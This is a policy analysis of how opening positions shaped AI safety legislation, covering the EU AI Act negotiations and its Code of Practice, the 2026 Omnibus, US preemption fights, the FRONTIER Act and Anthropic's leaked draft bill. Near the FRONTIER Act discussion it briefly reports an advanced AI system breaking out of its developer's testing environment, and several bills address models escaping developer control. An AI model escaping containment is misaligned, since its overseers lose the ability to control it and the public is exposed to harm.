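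Parliament's demands were broad, but SB 1047 went further in some respects. CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered a shutdown requirement or obligations for companies that supply computing power. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Parliament's success is therefore weak evidence about how a bill as demanding as SB 1047 would fare.

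### A late counteroffer from three governments

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators had agreed in a trilogue on stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. On November 10, France, Germany and Italy opposed Parliament's approach. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that Parliament's officials walked out of the talks. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules.

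Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI rather than from the technology itself. Under their proposal, each developer would follow a code of conduct and publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce some later if developers repeatedly broke the code. The governments also rejected a separate tier of rules for the most powerful models.

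This proposal was weaker than the Council's position from a year earlier, which would eventually have led to binding requirements. It also put the legislation at risk. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters story, reported that disagreements among major governments threatened to derail the law.

France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, but they could not block the law by themselves because the Council's voting rules require at least four governments for a blocking minority. They could probably have found a fourth, and other governments rarely like to outvote all three. Still, they needed another government's support to stop the law, whereas Governor Newsom could veto SB 1047 alone.

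Spain chaired the Council at the time and had to write a compromise. Its draft went to national ambassadors on November 28 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It kept binding duties and a stricter tier for the most powerful models. It also included codes of practice, but as a way for developers to show that they were obeying the law. Under the draft, the Commission could fine developers and have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market.

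### Whose position did the final law follow?

Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on December 8, after more than 37 hours of talks. They had settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first 22 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on those rules.

The official texts mostly support that judgment. The table leaves out the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models.

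| Subject | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final law | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Company checks its own compliance with adapted high-risk rules | Evaluation, for example with independent experts | Publish results of bias and security tests | Evaluation of the largest models, including simulated attacks; outside experts optional | Parliament |
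| Risk management | Adapted high-risk rules | Reduce foreseeable risks from every model | Left to codes of conduct | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the largest models | Parliament |
| Documentation | Technical file, and information for companies building on the system | Technical file and instructions; generative models also need a summary of copyrighted training data | Model card | Technical file, copyright policy and summary of training data | Parliament |
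| Threshold | None; depends on possible high-risk uses | None; covers all foundation models | None; same rules for all | Extra duties above 10^25 computing operations | None of them |
| Enforcement | Waits for a further legal act | Binding before release | No penalties at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | Parliament |

Parliament did somewhat less well than the table suggests, because the result is very different for small developers. Parliament wanted developers to evaluate every foundation model and reduce its risks. Under the final law, a model below the threshold needs a technical file, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and open-source models are exempt from much of this.

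The threshold moved closer to Parliament's position during the last ten days. Spain's draft had set it at 10^26 operations, the figure President Biden had used in an executive order that October, which CSIS describes as a benchmark for the EU negotiators. The final figure was 10^25, ten times lower. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so the lower threshold covers about eighteen models instead of about three. Many developers don't publish their computing figures, so the real numbers are probably higher.

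Parliament also won a say over later changes to the threshold. Spain wanted the Commission to update it through a procedure supervised by national governments, but warned those governments that a deal might require concessions to Parliament on such procedures. The final rule, officially reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, instead requires the Commission to use a procedure in which Parliament can object.

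One change went the other way, easing the rules for developers of smaller models. In November, Spain, which chaired the group of EU governments, proposed a draft that required all developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. The final law, agreed in December, requires this only for the largest models.

### Did Parliament's strong opening make the difference?

Spain's explanatory note is unusually direct evidence that an opening text influenced a later offer. In it, Spain told governments that the compromise combined elements of the Council's and Parliament's positions, and named Parliament's article on foundation models. If Parliament had copied the Council's text in June, Spain would have had no such article to include.

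But Parliament might have won similar rules with a milder text, because governments had their own reasons to change their minds. By late 2023, ministers had used ChatGPT, and the United States and Britain were both treating the most advanced models as a special risk. The Council had agreed on its position before any of this happened, so some of Parliament's apparent bargaining success may have been governments' delayed response to these events.

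Parliament had less success that same week with its demand to ban the police from using live facial recognition and similar technology in public places, and this outcome also complicates the case for strong openings. Governments obtained exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks, finding victims and pursuing suspects in certain serious crimes. They also secured an emergency procedure that lets the police use a high-risk tool before it has passed the usual checks. Agence Europe concluded that the Council had the upper hand on security.

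Parliament took ambitious opening positions on both police powers and model testing, so ambition alone can't explain why it did better on model testing. Governments probably cared more about police powers, and studies of earlier EU laws suggest that governments concede more easily on matters they care less about. Negotiators may have traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but the public texts don't show this.

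### Why the EU may reward an ambitious opening

Suppose the Council opens at 20 and Parliament at 80 on the earlier 0-to-100 scale of strictness (the numbers are invented), and both would prefer any law in that range to none. If they split the difference, the law ends up at 50. If Parliament had opened at 60, the law would have ended up at 40, so each extra point in Parliament's opening position adds half a point to the law.

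How far apart the two sides start may matter more in trilogues than in the earlier veto model, because trilogue negotiators need a text that both sides can defend as a compromise. In the veto model, the sponsor's first request has no effect on what the governor will sign.

The Council could have countered by opening at 0 instead of 20, which would have brought the midpoint back down to 40. But it had published its position six months before Parliament voted, so Parliament already knew the Council's position when it set its own. France, Germany and Italy effectively tried to lower the Council's opening position in November 2023, after negotiators had spent months working from the original.

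Time pressure probably helped too. Legislators hoped to finish before the end of 2023, ahead of the 2024 European elections, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023). By then, the institutions had worked on the law for more than two and a half years. Governments also wanted the rest of the Act, which would give companies one set of rules across the EU. If they had rejected Parliament's rules for foundation models outright, they could have lost the whole Act. Newsom, by contrast, could veto SB 1047 and still look active on AI by commissioning a report.

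Parliament faced the same deadline, which may be why it gave way on facial recognition. Pressure to reach a deal reduces the main risk of an ambitious opening, which is an impasse, but it doesn't guarantee that the ambitious side will get its way.

### Bargaining continued in the Code of Practice

According to CSIS, the AI Act states the four main duties for the largest models (evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity) in broad terms and leaves the specific measures to a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, publishing three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other means.

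The experts' first draft was thus an opening position in a second negotiation, and companies pushed back on it. The main dispute was about outside evaluation. Parliament had suggested independent experts in 2023, and the Act made them optional. The Code made them a requirement, but the final version lets a developer skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

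The second exception could matter a great deal while there are few qualified evaluators. Even so, a demand that Parliament had lost in the main negotiation came back in a slightly weaker form less than two years later. The experts also shortened the list of risks that every signatory must examine in depth. In the March 2025 draft, they moved large-scale illegal discrimination from that list to a list of risks for developers to consider, which angered civil rights groups.

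The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of these, but the Code covers far more incidents, since a single death is enough to require a report.

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The French government had fought for lighter rules partly on behalf of companies like Mistral, but Mistral could evidently accept binding rules despite its objections in 2023.

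The three governments had wanted codes instead of law, but the Code they got is backed by the AI Act. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that the Commission and the member states accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Without the Act, companies could have ignored the Code with no legal consequences.

### What happened when the EU separated liability?

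In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for people harmed by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Separating the liability directive from the AI Act meant that a dispute about lawsuits couldn't delay the Act, which became law in 2024 while the directive was still waiting. The separation didn't help the directive, because once the Act had passed, governments that disliked the liability rules could let them fail without giving up anything else they wanted. SB 1047 combined liability and safety duties in one bill, so Newsom's veto blocked both.

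The evidence that splitting a bill saves its safety rules and sacrifices liability is mixed. France, Germany and Italy did not mention liability in their November 2023 paper, so there is little sign that including liability would have defeated the Act. The EU also extended its general product liability rules to software in 2024, which let opponents of the separate liability directive argue that it was no longer necessary. In Illinois, SB 315 passed without new liability but left existing claims intact, so American sponsors have found a similar solution within a single bill.

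A sponsor who cares most about liability can protect it somewhat by keeping it in a bill that opponents partly want. A sponsor who cares more about testing and disclosure can move liability to a separate bill, which removes a possible reason to reject those requirements.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

In 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

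The amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It weakened a rule that was already in force, although according to the online guide it rolled back none. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Under the amended rule, they need only take measures that support such understanding.

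The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, which were the core of the Commission's original proposal and had the governments' support from the start. It left almost unchanged the rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament had fought for and three large governments had tried to remove. The threshold remained at 10^25 operations. This outcome does not fit well with the idea that reluctant governments would reverse the gains from a strong opening at the first chance.

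The amendment even strengthened one part of the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes some exceptions where national authorities remain in charge.

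Timing probably explains the difference better than the original bargaining. The model rules had applied since August 2025, and companies had a finished Code to follow. Most of the high-risk duties had not started, and companies could cite missing standards as a reason for delay. Legislators find it easier to postpone a duty that nobody yet performs than to repeal one that companies have already paid to meet. On this reasoning, the Illinois audit requirement, which doesn't begin until 2028, is more vulnerable to postponement than its strong vote suggests.

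The EU's lack of a single veto also protects laws less after they pass than it might seem to. EU institutions took more than three years to enact the AI Act, but they amended it in less than eight months because most of them agreed that the timetable for high-risk AI systems had become unworkable. If advocates in Parliament had held out for the old dates, companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

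The Commission could still reduce Parliament's gain on the threshold without a new law. It lists the threshold of 10^25 operations as under review and can change it through the procedure that Parliament won in 2023. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore the figure in Spain's November draft, and Parliament would have to object to stop the change.

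## What happened when opponents of state AI laws opened with an extreme demand in Congress?

The extreme demand failed, and later proposals restricted the states less and offered safety advocates much more. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years and offered almost nothing in return. The Senate rejected the plan by 99 votes to 1. By July 2026, a bipartisan House bill combined narrower limits on the states with audits, incident reports and a federal power to suspend dangerous models. By December, the leading drafts no longer overrode stronger state laws. Bargaining explains only part of this change, because alarming AI incidents and an election happened in the same period. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

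### Ten years, with nothing in return

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. This was an extreme form of preemption (when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject). Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have overridden all state laws specific to AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing."

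Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so Republicans didn't have to offer Democrats anything. However, the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out clauses that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this rule in June. Its new version required states to comply with the moratorium to get money from a federal broadband program. Law professor Gabriel Weil called the new money a "fig leaf", and Senator Ed Markey pointed out that the original moratorium was still in the text.

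The demand for a moratorium on state AI laws united politicians who rarely agree. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, both attacked it, and 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop it. Before the vote, Transformer raised the possibility that the moratorium's supporters might regret proposing it.

At the end of June, Senator Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, agreed to cut it from ten years to five and exempt some laws, including ones on child safety. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was certain to lose. But the late concession failed. Like Wiener's concessions on SB 1047, it came after many opponents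 had committed themselves in public.

By November, Republicans were looking for support for another attempt at preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months trying to find a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill that included preemption.

### What Obernolte offered for three years

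Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, eventually agreed. She wrote that she was responding to Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 4, she, Obernolte and four colleagues released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for public comment not yet introduced as a bill.

For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists what advocates would get in return. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire licensed auditors. The auditors would also judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which goes further than the Illinois audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the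 federal body that tests AI models, would get $100 million a year for three years.

Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate" leading state rules to national standards. Safety groups disagreed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI had started running advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out.

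The preemption clause also reached beyond frontier safety. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought most safety advocates would accept or at least tolerate federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replaced only state rules on those subjects. But courts had never interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause, and he expected them to read it broadly enough to displace other state rules too. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written.

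### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill built from the draft's rules on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the members had moved close to the one-to-one swap.

| Term | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
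| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Companies that need a yearly compliance audit | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Companies whose safety measures an outsider must judge | The same companies | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
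| Power to suspend a model | None, though attorneys general could seek court orders for violations | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal AI law | None |

The power to suspend a model was the largest gain for safety advocates. The Secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

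This clause would also have restrained the government by barring other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Companies therefore had their own reason to want a written procedure.

Advocates also gave up the whistleblower section and accepted that only about five companies would have to let an outsider judge whether their safety measures were good enough. But the new audit threshold would cover a start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI, while the $500 million thresholds in state law would not.

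Preemption would have lasted three years under the draft and has no end date in the new bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still treated the new bill as better than the draft, though it objected to preemption and the lack of whistleblower protection. ARI evidently gave more weight to the narrower scope and extra safety rules than to the missing end date.

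### The Senate talks

In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

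Cruz discussed the duty of care little more than a year after he had defended a moratorium that contained no safety rules. The duty resembled the "reasonable care" standard in the last version of SB 1047.

Other politicians wanted much stricter measures than the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Some advocates hope that a stricter proposal from someone else makes a moderate one look reasonable. If they are right, the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill should have benefited.

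The bill didn't benefit enough from the extreme opening demand to survive the month. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go and said that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns. In a September 16 letter to the Senate's leaders, ARI and other groups demanded, as their minimum terms, binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and the right of states to go further than Congress (ARI, 2026).

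That same day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safety rules, the preemption or the lack of time did the most to stall the talks.

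### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

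These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but that act would let the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterward. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. If a model were helping someone release a virus, that delay could matter a great deal unless the judge acted within hours. A company might reply that a mistaken suspension could cost it a lot of money, and that a judge is less likely than a politician to act on a grudge.

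The draft would have preempted state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, not get a license from it. Bullock warned that the evaluators would compete to offer companies the easiest check at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

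Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. New wording alone would not satisfy the critics, whose main comparisons with the FRONTIER Act were about the unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The center of the debate had moved again by December 4, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. The three did not include Anthropic's draft, the Senate negotiators' bill or Sanders's plan.

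- Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 she released a summary and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. She was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the new version.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced it in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
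- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. In the fall, Cantwell had also published a plan on catastrophic risk, and a House Democrat had published one on lawsuits against developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

These are opening positions and may not become law. Bills that don't pass expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then take control. President Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

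### Do stricter state laws raise the price of a federal deal?

In May 2026, just after the Illinois House passed SB 315, Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that the more the states require, the less advocates will concede to Congress. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, told him that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books." Obernolte was then offering transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. Hashim thought Illinois had made that offer untenable and that advocates would now accept nothing less than audits.

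As in the earlier reversion-point model, people who can block a bill reject anything worse than existing law. Suppose advocates value existing state laws at 10 a year and a federal replacement at 12 (the numbers are invented). Replacing the state laws with the federal one gains them 2. If preemption also stops states from passing future laws that advocates value at 5, they lose 3 and should refuse. If Illinois raises the value of existing state laws from 10 to 14, advocates lose 2 even if states can still pass future laws, so a federal sponsor has to offer more.

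The argument works only if advocates can block a bill, which in the Senate usually takes 41 votes. This may be why supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill, which 41 votes cannot block.

Supporters of a single national standard object to a patchwork of state laws, as OpenAI did when it opposed SB 1047. Obernolte argued that the FRONTIER Act would instead give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

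Bullock makes a stronger case for federal rules based on what states can do. Illinois requires companies to hire competent auditors, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write rules defining competence. Companies also pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. California can require a company to publish a safety framework but can't make the framework informative. He describes the one from Elon Musk's xAI as bare-bones. The federal government has far more experts and legal powers, and he thinks it should start building this capacity now because it can't do so in a few months during a crisis.

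Both arguments can be right, because stricter state laws may improve the terms advocates can demand while also making a deal less likely. If advocates won't accept less than 14 and the companies' allies won't offer more than 13, Congress passes nothing. People who agree with Bullock about federal capacity have more reason to worry about that than people who are happy to leave the work to the states.

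### Does the sequence of drafts support the argument?

This explanation fits the order of events fairly well. In mid-2025, when no state had a frontier safety law in force, the moratorium offered nothing in return. By May 2026, California and New York had transparency laws, and Obernolte was offering transparency requirements. The June draft added audits soon after Illinois legislators voted for them. Bullock notes that some of the draft's transparency clauses copied California's almost word for word, so state laws helped shape the federal text as well as what it offered in return.

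However, Trahan may have secured the audits before Illinois acted, since the 269-page draft had taken months to negotiate and was released only eight days after the Illinois House vote. The reporting deadline also raises doubt, because the June draft used California's slower deadlines even though New York already required reports within 72 hours. The sponsors adopted 72 hours only in July.

New events explain the power to suspend a model better than state law does, because none of the three states had given its government that power. On the day the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of them pointed out in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

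Advocates' demands also rose when state law hadn't changed much. In July, Bullock expected most of them to accept a one-to-one swap or stay neutral. In September, ARI and its allies wanted Congress to leave the states free to go further, citing the summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts. Bullock may have misjudged them in July, but if he was right, their demands rose more because of fear than because of legislation.

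Preemption disappeared from the new drafts in November because Democrats wrote most of them, after an election that had gone their way, and Obernolte was no longer a sponsor. Supporters of preemption haven't necessarily given it up, and they may ask for it again as soon as a bill needs Republican votes.

### Did ten years make three look moderate?

If the ten-year moratorium worked as an anchor, it should have made three years of preemption easier to accept. Trahan's agreement is the best evidence that this happened, since she had strongly supported AI oversight and still accepted broad preemption. But she got audits, reporting rules and federal funding in return, and named Mythos as her reason for agreeing. The ten-year moratorium had offered nothing in return, so her acceptance of a shorter term doesn't by itself show an anchoring effect.

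The groups that had fought the moratorium showed little sign of being anchored. They attacked the three-year version immediately, and the earlier fight may have made them respond faster.

The moratorium's supporters also lost time by opening with an extreme demand. In early 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had a frontier safety law to defend, they could have offered a modest federal transparency law in exchange for a few years of preemption. Hashim thinks a deal that year might have been the best they would ever get. Nobody knows whether Democrats would have accepted it, and Obernolte's long search for a co-sponsor suggests that many would not have. But the failed moratorium left the states free to legislate, and each new law gave advocates more to lose from preemption.

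Opponents did not get the extreme demand they opened with, and there is no clear sign that it helped them later. Its only achievement may have been to keep preemption on the agenda. For more than a year, almost every bipartisan proposal included some preemption, but industry would probably have insisted on that anyway.

### Can a cautious ally lower everyone else's demands?

Safety advocates worried about Anthropic's draft partly because of who wrote it. Legislators expect a trade association to ask for weak rules, but if Anthropic, which is known for favoring regulation, asks for them too, a senator can say that even Anthropic thinks the FRONTIER Act goes too far. Anyone who wants stronger rules then looks unreasonable.

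That effect did not appear in the next few weeks. The drafts that followed in November and December were stricter than both Anthropic's text and the original FRONTIER Act. The leak may have helped advocates by giving them something specific to attack and getting Anthropic to promise changes. But the drafters already wanted strict rules, and the legislators who are probably most open to Anthropic's view have not yet committed themselves. Its influence, if any, would appear later, in the text of a compromise.

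Anthropic also lacks the veto power that helped Governor Hochul make her text the basis of New York's law. Congress can ignore a company's draft, though it may not want to if the company's support would bring votes.

Anthropic's 2026 draft could even lead lawmakers to demand more in one respect. A year earlier, the company had endorsed SB 53, which gives California no power to block a model. In the draft, it accepted that the federal government should have that power, though it would be hard to use. A bill's sponsor can now treat that point as conceded and argue only about whether the government needs a judge's permission before blocking a model.

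## Does a strong bill create organized opposition, or does it form anyway?

Much of the opposition forms anyway. Technology trade groups objected to every major state bill on frontier AI from 2024 to 2026, including California's SB 53, which required little more than disclosure. But strictness made some difference. SB 1047 drew opposition from business groups outside the technology industry that did not oppose SB 53, and the Massachusetts Senate lost OpenAI's support when it went further than Illinois. Weakening a bill may win over a developer, but it probably won't end the trade groups' opposition.

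### Who took which side

The table shows where the main companies and groups stood. CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The American Innovators Network is a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. A dash marks an unknown position or sum.

| | SB 1047, California 2024 | SB 53, California 2025 | RAISE Act, New York 2025 | SB 315, Illinois 2026 | Senate bill, Massachusetts 2026 |
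|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favorable | Supported | — | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not registered | — | Supported | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | Not registered | Lobbied, position unclear | No stated position | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | Not registered | Lobbied, position unclear | No stated position | — |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | — |
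| CCIA | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | — | Opposed | Opposed |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | — | Objected to audits | — |
| NetChoice | — | — | Opposed | Opposed | — |
| American Innovators Network | — | — | Opposed | Opposed | — |
| Encode | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | — | — | Supported |
| Secure AI Project | — | Co-sponsored | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Disclosed lobbying money | No breakdown by bill | No breakdown by bill | At least $300,000 from the American Innovators Network, partly on other bills | — | — |

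The Signal (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately answer reporters' questions about SB 315. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* is the main source for positions on the Massachusetts bill.

Nobody can calculate how much opponents spent on each bill. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California in the third quarter of 2024, when SB 1047 reached Newsom. CalMatters (2024) found that most of the money paid for advertising, much of it against two bills that would have made technology companies fund journalism. LAist notes that California requires only a quarterly total and that Google's filing covered more than 30 bills.

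The filing does show that Google paid CCIA $7 million that quarter. A company can stay silent on an AI bill while a trade group it helps fund opposes the bill, so developers and trade groups are less separate than they appear in the table.

### What happened when Wiener asked for less

The best comparison is in California, where the same senator sponsored SB 1047 and the milder SB 53, and the same committee recorded positions on both. As of June 2024, 21 groups had registered opposition to SB 1047, including two that would have dropped their opposition if it were amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists nine groups opposed to the later bill.

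All nine groups had also opposed SB 1047. The twelve that dropped out included the land title and barricade associations, a fuel retailers' group and the National Federation of Independent Business. Most of the main technology groups stayed. This suggests that SB 1047's strictness drew opponents from other industries, but that the core of the opposition would have formed either way. The count is rough, since some groups may not have bothered to register against a bill that Wiener had amended only days earlier.

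The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association softened their position from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended," while BSA, a software trade group, hardened its position. In a joint letter, the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for his amendments but raised further objections. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, and called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error.

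They also complained that SB 53 ignored small companies with dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek. Yet the committee had listed the higher revenue threshold, which exempts smaller companies from most duties, among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The three groups may not have asked for that change, but a sponsor who satisfies one objection can easily create another.

### Investors against the RAISE Act

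In June 2025, the American Innovators Network sent New York legislators a memo opposing the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). One of the other two would have required developers to disclose information about their training data. It didn't require audits of dangerous models or ban their release, so the network was also objecting to less strict proposals.

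Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that by October the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. The network's Google ads against the RAISE Act, which ran from late June, appeared more than six million times. Legislators had removed the audits and the whistleblower section by then.

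The network's demand hardened as the bill got weaker. The June memo urged legislators to revise the bills, but the American Innovators Network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, told readers to ask Hochul for a veto. That may only reflect the stage the bill had reached, since a veto is the last way to stop a bill once it reaches the governor. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed the veto campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

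Bores told Transformer that he had shown leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and another in December 2024, before introducing the bill. Some gave detailed comments. He said California venture capital groups declined to suggest changes and later became some of the biggest spenders against the bill. If so, a milder draft would probably not have satisfied them. But Bores was fighting these groups and had reason to portray them as unreasonable.

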